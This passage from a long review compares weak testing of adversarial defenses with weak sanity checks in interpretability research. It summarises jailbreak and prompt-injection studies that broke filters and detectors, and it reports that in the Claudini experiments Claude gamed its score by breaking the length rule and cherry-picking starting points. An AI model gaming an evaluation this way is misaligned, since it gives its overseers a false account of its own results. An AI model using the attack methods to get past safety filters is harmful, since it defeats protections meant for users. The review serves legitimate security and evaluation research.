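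The randomization test has a similar asymmetry, since a map that changes may still be wrong. But mistakes in a saliency test are harder to notice than mistakes in an attack, which leaves an altered image that others can inspect. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) describes an error that let the changes grow to k · 8/255 after k stages of an attack. Anyone can detect this by subtracting the original image from the altered one. The 2018 bug that kept the Guided Backpropagation maps from changing was less obvious, because the experimenters had reason to expect unchanged maps from that method. Mistakes in attacks can also be hard to notice, however. The one in the pruning attack lasted two years, since the attack did fool a network, but that network was a faulty copy of the defense.

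### Who wants the method to fail?

A defense needs a worst-case test because it has to hold against someone who wants it to fail. If it gives a wrong answer on 1% of images, an attacker who can choose among images will send one of those, so its average accuracy hardly matters. For saliency maps, a comparison over typical images is a reasonable start, because a method that misleads its user on 1% of ordinary photographs may still be worth using.

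Computer security also had conventions for such tests. Carlini and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs' 1883 principle that a system should stay secure even if the opponent knows how it works. A defender may keep a secret, such as an encryption key, only if it is easy to replace and cannot be extracted by querying the system. Saliency research had no comparable rule about what a map must withstand.

This contrast has exceptions. Some researchers study defenses without expecting an attack, to learn how a system behaves in the worst case or how far it falls short of human vision, but they still test against an imagined attacker with unlimited patience. Explanations can also have real opponents, such as a company that hides a biased model from a regulator. However, *Birds look like cars* (2025), a study of attacks on networks designed to be interpretable, notes that most researchers who study attacks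 on explanations aim to improve the explanations. The randomization test involves no opponent, only a network that has learned nothing.

### Why did reviewers miss the problems?

Lipton and Steinhardt wrote *Troubling Trends* for an ICML workshop. They criticize four habits: presenting speculation as explanation, failing to identify what caused an improvement, using mathematics to impress, and misusing language. They suggest, and label as speculation, that these habits may arise because strong results excuse weak arguments and because the field had grown faster than its supply of experienced reviewers. Overworked reviewers may fall back on a mental checklist, or accept a flawed paper because rejecting it doesn't guarantee that anyone will fix the flaw.

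Thermometer encoding is a good example of the first habit, though Lipton and Steinhardt do not use it. Buckman and coauthors attributed its high accuracy to breaking the network's linearity, when the main cause was that gradient attacks no longer worked. One of the remedies in *Troubling Trends* is the ablation study, which removes the parts of a method one at a time to see which matter, but it would not have exposed this mistake. Buckman and coauthors had in effect done an ablation by testing the encoding with and without adversarial training. They used the same weak attack both times, so both accuracy figures were too high.

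Reviewers could still have noticed that the paper's black-box attack was more effective than its white-box attack. For most of the other defenses, they would have had to write a new attack. According to Carlini and colleagues, the 2018 team spent five times as long rebuilding the defenses as attacking them, and no reviewer can be expected to do that much work for a single paper.

Lack of time is a poor excuse for missing the saliency problem, since randomizing a network's weights and comparing the maps by eye take little work. Reviewers had little reason to ask for this test because the maps already highlighted what people expected to see.

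In both fields the flaw made the method look better. Masked gradients raise a defense's measured accuracy, and a map that mostly copies the edges of an image looks clean and sensible. Suppose 20 defenses all have a true robust accuracy of 40%, but ten of them mask their gradients and score 70%. If a conference accepts the ten with the highest scores, every defense it accepts will be flawed. Real reviewers did not select on scores alone, since ICLR also accepted the two adversarial training papers, whose figures were modest and accurate. But even a weaker preference for high numbers or attractive pictures would favor flawed methods.

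A similar effect in auctions is called the winner's curse, where the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated the prize the most. Sculley, Snoek and colleagues argued in *Winner's Curse?* (2018), a position paper for the ICLR workshop track, where the first version of the saliency result also appeared, that rigor in machine learning may not have kept up with empirical progress. They argued that this had slowed progress in some cases and that incentives were partly responsible. Lipton and Steinhardt, who cite the paper, want reviewers to ask whether they would have accepted a submission if its authors had done a worse job. For a defense, this means asking whether a weaker attack would have improved the paper's chances, which would mean that the review process rewards weak attacks.

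### Was it a crisis?

In 2018, critics who reran the original attacks or redrew the saliency maps got much the same results, but the results did not mean what people had thought. Lipton and Steinhardt use the word "crisis" for a different problem in other fields, such as psychology, where a 2015 study suggested that many published findings could not be reproduced. They praise machine learning for its progress on reproducibility.

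In 2018, readers had good reason to distrust any new figure for a defense's robust accuracy. Carlini and colleagues wrote in early 2019 that most papers proposing defenses soon turned out to be wrong, and they cited 17 studies. They also estimated that only one paper re-evaluated existing defenses for every ten that proposed new ones. Many claims had therefore probably never been tested against a serious attack.

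"Crisis" is too strong a word for saliency maps, because only some of the methods failed the randomization test and there were few published numerical results to retract. But the problem lasted longer. Athalye and colleagues posted their attacks within days of ICLR's decisions, while Guided Backpropagation had been in circulation for about four years before *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* appeared. The defenses may have been refuted sooner partly because they made precise claims, so critics knew what to attack.

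### Did anyone connect the two at the time?

Several people worked on both subjects. Ian Goodfellow coauthored both *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* and thermometer encoding, one of the broken defenses. He then joined Carlini and others in writing the 2019 guide to evaluating defenses. Zachary Lipton had earlier written a critique of the idea of interpretability, and he coauthored the pruning defense and *Troubling Trends*. Jacob Steinhardt had coauthored one of the two certified defenses that Athalye and colleagues left out of their count.

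Moritz Hardt, who also co-wrote the saliency paper, had helped show that neural networks can memorize random labels. That study inspired the test with shuffled labels. Lipton and Steinhardt praise the study as careful empirical work that needed no new algorithm, and they thank Goodfellow and Hardt for comments on their draft.

Despite these connections, the 2018 papers do not draw the parallel. Athalye and colleagues cite no work on saliency maps. Adebayo and colleagues cite attacks on saliency maps, but none of the studies that broke defenses. Lipton and Steinhardt fault several of their own papers, but not the one on the pruning defense. They come close to the saliency problem when they criticize the loose use of "deconvolution", since one of the papers they cite for this introduced the method that Guided Backpropagation extends. However, they object only to the terminology.

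Etmann and colleagues linked the two subjects soon afterwards, but they asked why robust networks have clearer saliency maps, not why both fields had relied on weak tests. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, cite *Troubling Trends* and use saliency maps as a case study of untested intuition, but they do not discuss the broken defenses. The idea that the two failures had a common cause is therefore a retrospective inference from the papers, not something their authors reported.

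## Did defense research adopt adaptive evaluation?

Research on image defenses adopted adaptive evaluation, though often only nominally. By 2020 nearly every new defense at the main machine learning conferences came with an adaptive attack, but many of those attacks were too weak. Research on language-model defenses then largely went back to fixed lists of known attacks, and stronger attackers defeated most of the defenses they tried to break.

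### The 2018 rules and per-image scoring

Athalye and colleagues ended their study of the ICLR defenses with three rules for anyone proposing a defense: state a realistic threat model, make specific and testable claims, and evaluate against adaptive attacks. They acknowledged that much of this repeated earlier advice.

A realistic threat model may keep some facts secret from the attacker, but it should at least let them know the network's architecture and training algorithm, and send inputs to the network. A testable claim needs a complete description of the defense, including every setting, and ideally the code and the trained network. They suggested running several attacks and counting the defense as failing on an image if any of them fools the network.

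Let c(a, x) be 1 if the network still classifies image x correctly under attack a, and 0 if it does not. A paper that runs several attacks and reports the most successful one gives

min over a of [ mean over x of c(a, x) ],

while Athalye and colleagues wanted

mean over x of [ min over a of c(a, x) ].

These can differ with only two images and two attacks. Suppose attack 1 fools the network only on image A, and attack 2 fools it only on image B.

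| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Worst case for the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | wrong | correct | wrong |
| Image B | correct | wrong | wrong |
| Accuracy | 50% | 50% | 0% |

A real attacker can run both attacks and use whichever result works, so the network isn't safe on either image. Per-image accuracy can never be higher than accuracy under the best single attack. Carlini and colleagues repeated the advice in their 2019 guide, though they noted that the two figures are often close in practice. Per-image scoring also avoids a common problem in comparing defenses, where one looks better against one attack and its rival looks better against another, leaving it unclear which is more robust.

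### The 2019 checklist

The guide turned the rules into a checklist with three levels, and the first item is a warning against following the list mindlessly. Omitting a top-level item, such as a threat model or an adaptive attack, can completely invalidate a paper's claims. The middle level lists pitfalls that affect many defenses, and the last level covers special cases.

Much of the list is about checking the attack. An evaluator should double the number of steps and confirm that the attack does not succeed more often. If a defense makes random choices, the evaluator should hold them constant and confirm that the attack then works. Anyone who invents an attack should first try it on a defense already known to be broken, because it is easy to write an attack that never works.

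The first of these checks would have exposed adversarial logit pairing, whose released code ran PGD for only 20 steps. Carlini and colleagues write that with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, white-box attacks generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, while black-box attacks may need more than 100,000 queries. In some cases, white-box attacks had needed a million steps.

Other items deal with research habits. If a defense claimed 99% accuracy and a later attack reduced it to 80%, a new paper should compare its results with the 80%. Designers should not test a network only with the attack they used to train it, since the network may have learned to resist only that attack.

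The guide also corrects a misuse of earlier work. Carlini and Wagner's 2017 tests included an attacker who did not know about the defense, to show that some detectors failed even then. Other researchers cited this to justify testing against such an attacker alone. Carlini and Wagner later regretted not ruling that out and asked people to stop citing their paper for this purpose.

### Thirteen defenses with adaptive attacks

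In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Mądry asked whether better evaluation had led to better defenses. The share of defenses tested against adaptive attacks had risen from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They picked thirteen recent defenses from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Almost all of the designers had tried adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues still reduced the accuracy of every defense well below the original claim. Most of the thirteen were no more robust than a baseline network without the defense.

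Tramèr and colleagues broke the defenses without the kind of new techniques that attackers had needed in 2018, so they attributed the flawed evaluations to how people used existing techniques. Designers often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defense without adapting it to their own. Attack papers may have encouraged this by describing only the final, successful attack and not how the researchers found it. Tramèr and colleagues therefore documented their whole process for each defense, from first reading the paper to the last attempt.

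Their attacks were consistently simpler than the designers' own attacks. A complicated defense often has only one or two parts that matter, and an attack aimed at those parts is easier to run and debug than one aimed at every part at once.

A less obvious problem was the loss function, the number that an attack tries to increase. In several papers, it measured success so poorly that an attack could have maximized it perfectly and still failed. Suppose a defense rejects any image whose suspicion score d is above 0.5, and let m be the margin by which a wrong class beats the correct one. An attacker who maximizes m − d prefers an image with m = 3 and d = 0.9, which scores 2.1, to an image with m = 0.5 and d = 0.3, which scores 0.2. But the defense rejects the first image, even though the second would have fooled it.

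The attacker can fix this by maximizing the smaller of m and 0.5 − d, which is positive only if the image fools both the classifier and the detector. This value is −0.4 for the rejected image and 0.2 for the successful one. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if higher values always mean a stronger attack.

One of the thirteen defenses, accepted at ICLR 2020, masked gradients on purpose, two years after the ICML paper had warned against this. It replaced the usual ReLU with k-Winners-Take-All, a function that keeps the k largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. With k = 2, the values (5, 3, 2.9, 1) become (5, 3, 0, 0). If the third value rises from 2.9 to 3.1, the result jumps to (5, 0, 3.1, 0). Small changes to an image therefore cause large jumps inside the network, so the gradient at any one point is a poor guide to the network's behavior nearby.

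Several designers also claimed that their defense worked best when combined with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues found that many of these combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone, because the designers had trained against an attack that failed to find the adversarial examples, as had happened with thermometer encoding.

Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defenses to illustrate different ideas rather than at random, so the result can't be used to estimate what share of all published defenses would fail. But they reported every defense they had selected at the start, and the designers acknowledged the attacks in every case but one, where nobody replied. The paper's main conclusion was that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", since no single strategy would have broken all thirteen.

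### AutoAttack and RobustBench

In 2020 Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein automated part of the evaluation with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One of these increases the usual cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a loss that doesn't change when a network multiplies all its logits by the same number, which can otherwise make gradients vanish. The third attack looks for the smallest change to the image that changes its predicted class. The fourth changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that help, so it needs no gradients. AutoAttack counts an image as safe only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks, which is the per-image scoring that Athalye and colleagues had asked for.

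The set prevents common mistakes such as choosing too few steps, choosing a bad step size, or reporting only the attack that did the least damage. It also makes results comparable. Croce, Hein and others used it as the standard test for RobustBench, a public ranking of defenses they started the same year.

RobustBench accepts only networks that have generally nonzero gradients, always give the same output for the same image, and don't run an optimization loop when they classify. These conditions exclude all three kinds of obfuscated gradients that had misled people in 2018, which is largely why the ranking is reliable. AutoAttack can still greatly overestimate the robustness of a defense that doesn't meet them. The "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" defense of 2024 did well under AutoAttack, but its randomness and its way of combining predictions masked the gradients, and an adaptive attack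 then broke it.

Within the limits, the ranking shows real but slow progress. By 2024 the best CIFAR-10 networks kept more than 70% accuracy at a budget of 8/255, compared with 47% for Mądry and colleagues' network under PGD in 2018. The leading entries still use adversarial training, the method that held up in the 2018 study, but with larger networks and much more data.

Little of this protects the systems that people use. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) ran ordinary PGD on publicly available image models and gave the resulting pictures to commercial models that answer questions about images, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They tried hundreds of attacks meant to make a model mistake one person for another or overlook explicit content, and succeeded between 22% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the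 task. They deliberately used no new attack method, so these success rates are a lower bound on what an attacker can achieve.

### Language models and the return of fixed tests

A language model faces two main kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get the model to produce something its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, someone else hides instructions in a web page, email or other text that the model reads while working for the user. Researchers usually report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that work, so a lower rate is better for the defender.

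*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that most defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections had faced only weak tests. Designers reused fixed sets of prompts that had worked on older models, or ran a general attack program without adapting it to the defense. Nasr and colleagues consider this testing worse than that done in image research a decade earlier.

They tested twelve defenses with four kinds of attack: gradient-based methods, attacks written by a language model trained by trial and error, a search program that keeps and varies the most successful texts, and attacks written by people. For each defense, they chose the attack that seemed most likely to work. The table gives the main results.

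| Kind of defense | Defenses tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Over 95% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Separate filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Over 90%, but 71% for PIGuard |
| Hidden checks that the attacker should not know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case for Data Sentinel, 95% for MELON |

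Attacks had succeeded far less often in the fixed tests. On a standard set of prompt injections, the success rate against the prompting defenses was as low as 1%, and the MetaSecAlign paper had reported 2%. Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking the defenses by these figures, because each was tested on a different benchmark. The useful comparison is between the old and new figures for the same defense.

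The results for MELON support Kerckhoffs' principle that a defense should not depend on keeping its design secret. MELON runs the model a second time with a hidden dummy task and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions again. An attack that didn't use knowledge of this design succeeded 76% of the time, and one that did succeeded 95% of the time.

In one respect, language models are harder to test than image classifiers. A simple program such as PGD finds attacks on image classifiers far better than any person can, but people were still better than programs at attacking language models. More than 500 people took part in an online competition, and on a selected set of scenarios they collectively succeeded in every one, while the search program succeeded in 69%. Because this compares hundreds of people with a single program, it is weak evidence of any one person's skill, but it does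 show that an automated test alone can miss attacks that people find.

Nasr and colleagues see some value in the defenses. Filters, for example, are easy to install and block unsophisticated attackers. The training results, however, match an earlier finding from image research that training on a fixed set of attacks did not protect against new ones. Adversarial training worked only when the designer searched for new attacks throughout training.

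Many evaluations of backdoor defenses also omit adaptive attacks. A backdoor is hidden behavior planted in a model during training and later activated by a trigger, such as a small pattern in an image. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defenses published between 2018 and 2025. Only about 58% considered an adaptive attacker, with roughly 55% at AI conferences and 67% at security conferences. This modest gap is consistent with security researchers having firmer conventions for such tests. More than 73% of the defenses relied on MNIST or CIFAR-10, even though Carlini and Wagner had warned in 2017 against drawing conclusions from MNIST alone. However, about 80% of the papers released their code, compared with four of the nine in the 2018 case study.

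### Is the problem still well defined?

Better evaluation habits may not be enough. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper presented at ICML, that the problems themselves have become harder to define, solve and evaluate. Jailbreaks, for example, have no perturbation budget, since any text may be an attack, and no correct label to check against, since nobody has formally defined a harmful answer.

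Researchers therefore often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. These judges make mistakes, for example by counting every answer that isn't a refusal as harmful, and attackers can fool them. If a defense contains a filter similar to the judge, the two will miss the same harmful answers and the defense will score almost perfectly. Companies also update their models without notice, so a second team may be unable to repeat the first team's test.

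These points make two of the 2018 rules harder to follow. Without a limit on the attacker, a threat model barely specifies which attacks a defense should withstand, and without a definition of harm, researchers cannot make a claim that an experiment could clearly refute. Rando and colleagues recommend that researchers who want scientific understanding work on narrower, formal problems, as image researchers did with small changes to pixels. They add that research on real-world security can still be valuable without such definitions if the possible harm is clear and immediate.

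Rando and colleagues also discuss several objections. One is that the added difficulty is a sign of maturity, because the field has moved from toy problems to real ones. Another is that newer models are clearly harder to attack than older ones. They accept that this may be true on average, but reply that most models still fail against a determined attacker. Their reply is strong for jailbreaks but weaker for prompt injections, where, as they acknowledge, success can be as clear as whether the model sent an email the user never asked for.

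### System-level defenses against prompt injection

That clarity makes a stricter test possible. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark that writes new prompt injections for each defense instead of reusing a fixed list. A language model reviews which earlier attempts succeeded, proposes an explanation, and writes another. It has only six rounds, and its only feedback is whether each attempt worked. The researchers tested ten defenses on five AI agents, which are models that can use tools such as email or a bank account.

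Fixed tests again made many defenses look better than they were. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the fixed attack never got past PIGuard, but the adaptive one succeeded 28.0% of the time. Against another filter, DataFilter, the success rate rose from 12.6% with the fixed attack to 33.4% with the adaptive one. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the agent, the fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time even without a defense, so a low success rate in that test is not evidence that a defense works.

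Some defenses, which Ma and colleagues call system-level, held up much better. Filters try to recognize malicious text, whereas these defenses limit what the agent may do, so the attacker's wording makes no difference if the rules are right. Progent allows only the tool calls that follow from the user's request. CaMeL and ROPE track where each piece of information came from, so that text from an untrusted web page can't determine, for instance, who receives a payment.

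The difference was clearest for vague requests. A user may ask an agent to pay a named person a stated sum, or may tell it to do everything on an online to-do list. In the second case, an attacker can write the injection as an ordinary task that doesn't look suspicious. The adaptive attack got past PIGuard 54.2% of the time for vague requests like this, compared with 17.3% when the user had specified everything. Against Progent, ROPE and a third system-level defense, DRIFT, it succeeded at most 11% of the time for any type of request.

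CaMeL was the most effective defense overall, but with four of the five agents it also caused the largest drop in the share of ordinary tasks completed. DRIFT lowered that share by 18 percentage points with GPT-4o-mini and 25 with Claude Haiku 4.5. Progent and ROPE lowered it by at most 7 points.

There are reasons not to treat these defenses as proven. An attacker with six rounds and no knowledge of the defense is far weaker than the one the 2018 rules require. Nasr and colleagues, whose search could see PIGuard's confidence score, got past that filter 71% of the time. The two studies used different models and tasks, but the stronger attacker did better, as one would expect. Some members of the AutoDojo team had also designed ROPE, although the attacks had some success against PIGuard and DRIFT, which team members had designed too.

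The scoring could be stricter as well. AutoDojo must produce a text that differs from all the attacks it started with, and it succeeded less often than the fixed attack against some weak defenses. Under the per-image rule of 2018, an evaluator would count a case as unsafe if either attack worked. Still, unlike most of the twelve, the better system-level defenses offer a reason why rewording an attack should not help.

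### Can agents run the adaptive attacks?

Adaptive evaluation is slow because somebody has to study each defense. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of this work language models could do. A model received the code of an image defense and 1,000 images, and had to produce adversarial examples. The attack succeeded if it cut the defense's accuracy to less than half.

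To collect defenses, the researchers started from more than 600,000 papers and narrowed these down to 211 distinct defenses with public code. Most still did not run after a few hours of work, usually because of outdated software or missing instructions. In the end, they could reproduce 46 papers, which gave 51 working versions. They added 24 defenses from an online course, which implement the same kinds of ideas in clean, simple code. More authors release their code than in 2018, but readers often still can't use it to check the claims.

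In the first version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), from March 2025, the best models broke 75% of the course exercises but only 21% of the real defenses. In the conference version that July, a combination of several agents broke 87% of the exercises and 37% of the real defenses. The best single model mentioned in that version, Claude Opus 4, broke 30% of the real defenses. Current models would probably do better.

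Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest model on real defenses in the first version, got 31 of the 51 defenses to run in the required form and made 22 of those differentiable. It achieved a useful single FGSM step on 13 and a full PGD attack on 11. It never found the right fix for defenses whose obfuscated gradients pointed in a useless direction, although BPDA had been public for seven years. Giving it the published attack on a defense hardly improved its success rate.

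*Claudini* (2026) reports a more successful kind of automation. Its team gave coding agents more than 30 published methods for attacking language models, a program that scored new methods, and a fixed amount of computing power. The agents wrote a method, tested it, read the result and tried again, about 100 times. Their best method succeeded on 80% of unseen harmful requests against a safety filter from OpenAI, compared with 48% for the best existing method. Their methods reached 100% against the largest version of MetaSecAlign, compared with 82% for the best existing method after careful tuning.

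The agents produced few new ideas. They mostly combined parts of published attacks and adjusted the settings, and they did much worse without the library of earlier methods. Tramèr and colleagues had similarly found in 2020 that known tools, properly used, were enough to break all thirteen defenses.

Claudini argues that surviving such a search should be the minimum for any new defense. This is sensible, since the search takes designers little effort and they could no longer say they had no time to write a strong attack. But it doesn't replace an attack written for the defense. The agents beat MetaSecAlign with better general-purpose attacks, which they had developed on unrelated models without knowing anything about that defense. A defense whose weakness is hidden in some unusual way could survive the same search, just as defenses based on noise and rounding survived PGD. Designers could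 also start tuning their defenses against the agent, which would make it another fixed test.

Agents can also mislead an evaluator in a new way, by gaming the score. In one run against the safety filter, Claude stopped finding real improvements after about 95 attempts. It then made its attack text longer than the rules allowed and searched for random starting points that happened to score well. The reported loss fell sharply, but the attacks worked no better on requests the team had held back, which revealed the gaming.

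## Did interpretability research adopt falsifiable claims?

Interpretability research only partly adopted falsifiable claims. The 2018 randomization tests compared saliency maps with a random alternative, and researchers later applied the same idea to newer methods and found similar problems. But in 2026 researchers were still arguing that such tests should be standard. Some also argued that passing them proves little, because several incompatible explanations can fit the same network equally well.

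### From an intuition to a testable hypothesis

In 2020 Leavitt and Morcos argued that interpretability researchers relied too heavily on intuition. They mainly objected that papers rarely stated a hypothesis specific enough to be proven wrong. They also criticized attractive pictures that nobody had checked, the lack of measurements, and the absence of experiments on people, even for methods meant to help people understand a network.

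Their first case study was saliency maps. Besides the randomization tests, they cite two experiments with human participants. Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that saliency maps did not help people predict how a network would answer questions about images. Alqaraawi and colleagues found that the maps helped people only slightly in predicting a network's output.

The second case study was on single neurons. Researchers often describe a neuron by the image that activates it most, which can be misleading. Leavitt and Morcos repeat an example from Huszár, in which a neuron responds to random static but its computed "best" image is a plain gray square, which is the average of all static images but looks like almost none of them.

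Other researchers describe a neuron by the kind of input it responds to. Radford and colleagues found a neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Donnelly and Roegiest switched that neuron off, and the network still recognized sentiment about as well as before. Such an experiment is limited because training had adapted the rest of the network to the neuron's presence. Leavitt and Morcos therefore penalized neurons that respond mainly to one class during training. The networks largely did without such neurons, and some performed better.

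They use this topic to show how to strengthen a vague hypothesis in four steps:

1. Neurons that respond to one feature are the foundation of how a network works. No experiment could refute this, because nobody has said what it would mean for them not to be the foundation.
2. If such neurons are important, researchers should find some. This prediction can fail, but a few such neurons may exist by chance, and finding one does not show that the network uses it.
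3. If a network needs such neurons for its best accuracy, switching them off should lower its accuracy. This version names a cause, an experiment and a result.
4. If a network needs neurons that respond to curves, switching them off should lower its accuracy on round objects, and the most selective neurons should matter most. If the network instead spreads its representation of curves over many neurons, removing that combined pattern should do more damage than removing single neurons.

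The last version is much better because it includes a rival hypothesis and specifies which result would favor it. Leavitt and Morcos also say it separates what is necessary from what is sufficient, which seems too generous. Both experiments delete something, so neither can show that what remains would be enough. Deletion can also miss a part that the network uses if the network holds the same information elsewhere. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that removing a single direction from a network's activations is not a test of necessity.

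### Control tasks for probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from a network's internal activations. High accuracy suggests that the network represents the property, but a powerful probe may have learned the task itself, using the activations only to recognize each word.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. For a task with 45 parts of speech, they draw one of the 45 labels at random for each word in the vocabulary and use it wherever the word occurs. "Dog" might always get label 12 and "run" always label 3. Grammar is no help with these labels, so a probe has to memorize them word by word. The difference between its two scores is called selectivity:

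selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

They tested this on activations from the first layer of ELMo, a language model.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The largest probe gained a tenth of a point in accuracy on the real task, but it could learn almost any labeling of the vocabulary, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Dropout, the most popular method of regularizing probes, did not reliably help, but shrinking the hidden layer to an unusually small size did.

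Selectivity can also change a conclusion about the network. Linear probes identified parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to tell which word is present, which would help a probe memorize.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that a network's activations cannot contain the answers to a random task. Each random label depends only on the word, and the activations contain information about which word it is, so the score on random labels may depend on the network as well as the probe. The paper's method, which replaces the usual classifier with prompts, reached 74.48% on random labels, about 20 points below its score on real ones. By that measure it was the least selective method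 in the comparison, but other experiments in the paper indicated the opposite.

Researchers still use control tasks despite this objection. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, presents them as a baseline for probe accuracy. *Refit the Probe* reports that its control probes performed at chance, while nearly all of its real probes were close to 100% accurate.

Researchers also adapt the controls to their own tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether inserting an internal state from a chain of reasoning into the model will succeed. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well using only a state's position. One control gives every state at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position.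 All 50 main probes beat the second control, which is good evidence that they use more than position.

### Interpretable features in random networks

Sparse autoencoders, or SAEs, are a newer method for finding concepts in language models. Researchers had found that single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. One explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more features than it has neurons, each as a direction in the space of its activations. An SAE is a small network trained to rewrite an activation vector x as a combination of a few active features out of many:

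x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

The encoder computes the strengths z, most of which are zero, and the decoder holds the directions d. An SAE can have tens of thousands of features, so researchers automate the labeling. A language model processes passages that activate a feature and generates a short description. A model then uses that description to predict where else the feature is active, and researchers treat accurate predictions as evidence that the feature is interpretable.

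In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the 2018 weight randomization test to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They trained SAEs on Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomized versions of the same models. In many settings, the SAEs for the randomized models reconstructed activations about as well as those for the trained models, and their features were about as easy to describe.

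In a control, a trained model received fresh random noise in place of each word, and the interpretability score fell to near chance. The score can therefore detect when the input has no structure, but it often fails to detect when the network is untrained.

A likely reason is that language is already sparse, since most words are absent from most sentences, and a random network preserves much of this structure. A feature that responds to a single word is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues checked this by measuring how widely each feature's activity was spread across words. The spread grew in later layers of trained models, as expected if those layers represent more abstract concepts, while features in random models kept responding to one or a few words.

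The result is therefore a criticism of averaged scores more than of SAEs. The paper's earlier title said that SAEs "can interpret randomly initialized transformers", while the newer one is only about the metrics. Heap and colleagues allow that an SAE may correctly describe the simple computation a random network performs. Binder and colleagues similarly defended saliency maps that keep showing an object's outline.

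Other studies had found clearer differences. Bricken and colleagues could distinguish trained one-layer models from random ones by their interpretability scores, and Karvonen and colleagues found much more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones. Heap and colleagues also found a gap in their smallest models, but it narrowed as the models grew.

### Autoencoders with random parts

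*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) first tested SAEs on artificial data with known correct features. It then randomized parts of the SAE instead of the language model, which stayed trained.

Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the true features and built each data point from about 20 of them. They gave the SAEs exactly 3,200 features and set the number of active features to the correct value. They counted a true feature as recovered if an SAE direction had a cosine similarity of at least about 0.8 to it, where 1 means the same direction. They measured reconstruction by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for always guessing the average.

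When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs recovered almost none (BatchTopK found three of the 3,200), and their explained variance was about 0.67.

In the more realistic version, some features appeared in one data point out of 16 and others in one out of 300,000. All four designs reached an explained variance of about 0.71, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common. The designs could reconstruct the data well without the remaining features because the most common 8% accounted for more than half of all appearances.

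Korznikov and colleagues argue that real data would be even harder, because their artificial features occur independently of one another. That is not certain, since their test is also more crowded, with one active feature for every five dimensions, compared with one for every 14 in their main comparison on a language model. Still, TopK's success with equally common features shows that crowding alone did not make recovery impossible. On a separate benchmark with related features, TopK again matched the true features most closely, and the other designs did much worse despite high explained variance.

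For the second test they trained SAEs on activations from Gemma-2-2B, a language model from Google, and compared them with three restricted versions:

- **Frozen decoder:** the directions stay random, and only the encoder learns.
- **Frozen encoder:** the patterns that activate each feature stay random, and the SAE learns only the directions and activation thresholds.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction may move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

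The probing score measured how well the single best feature predicts a concept such as a text's sentiment. The editing score measured whether changing features could make the model output, for instance, that Paris is in Japan, while still outputting that people there speak French. The best restricted version scored 0.87 on interpretability, 0.69 on probing and 0.73 on editing, compared with 0.90, 0.72 and 0.72 for a fully trained SAE.

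These headline figures take the best restricted version for each measure. For BatchTopK, no single version matched the trained SAE on everything:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Across two language models and three layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing, so "match" overstates the overall result. The frozen encoder did much worse on interpretability, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7.

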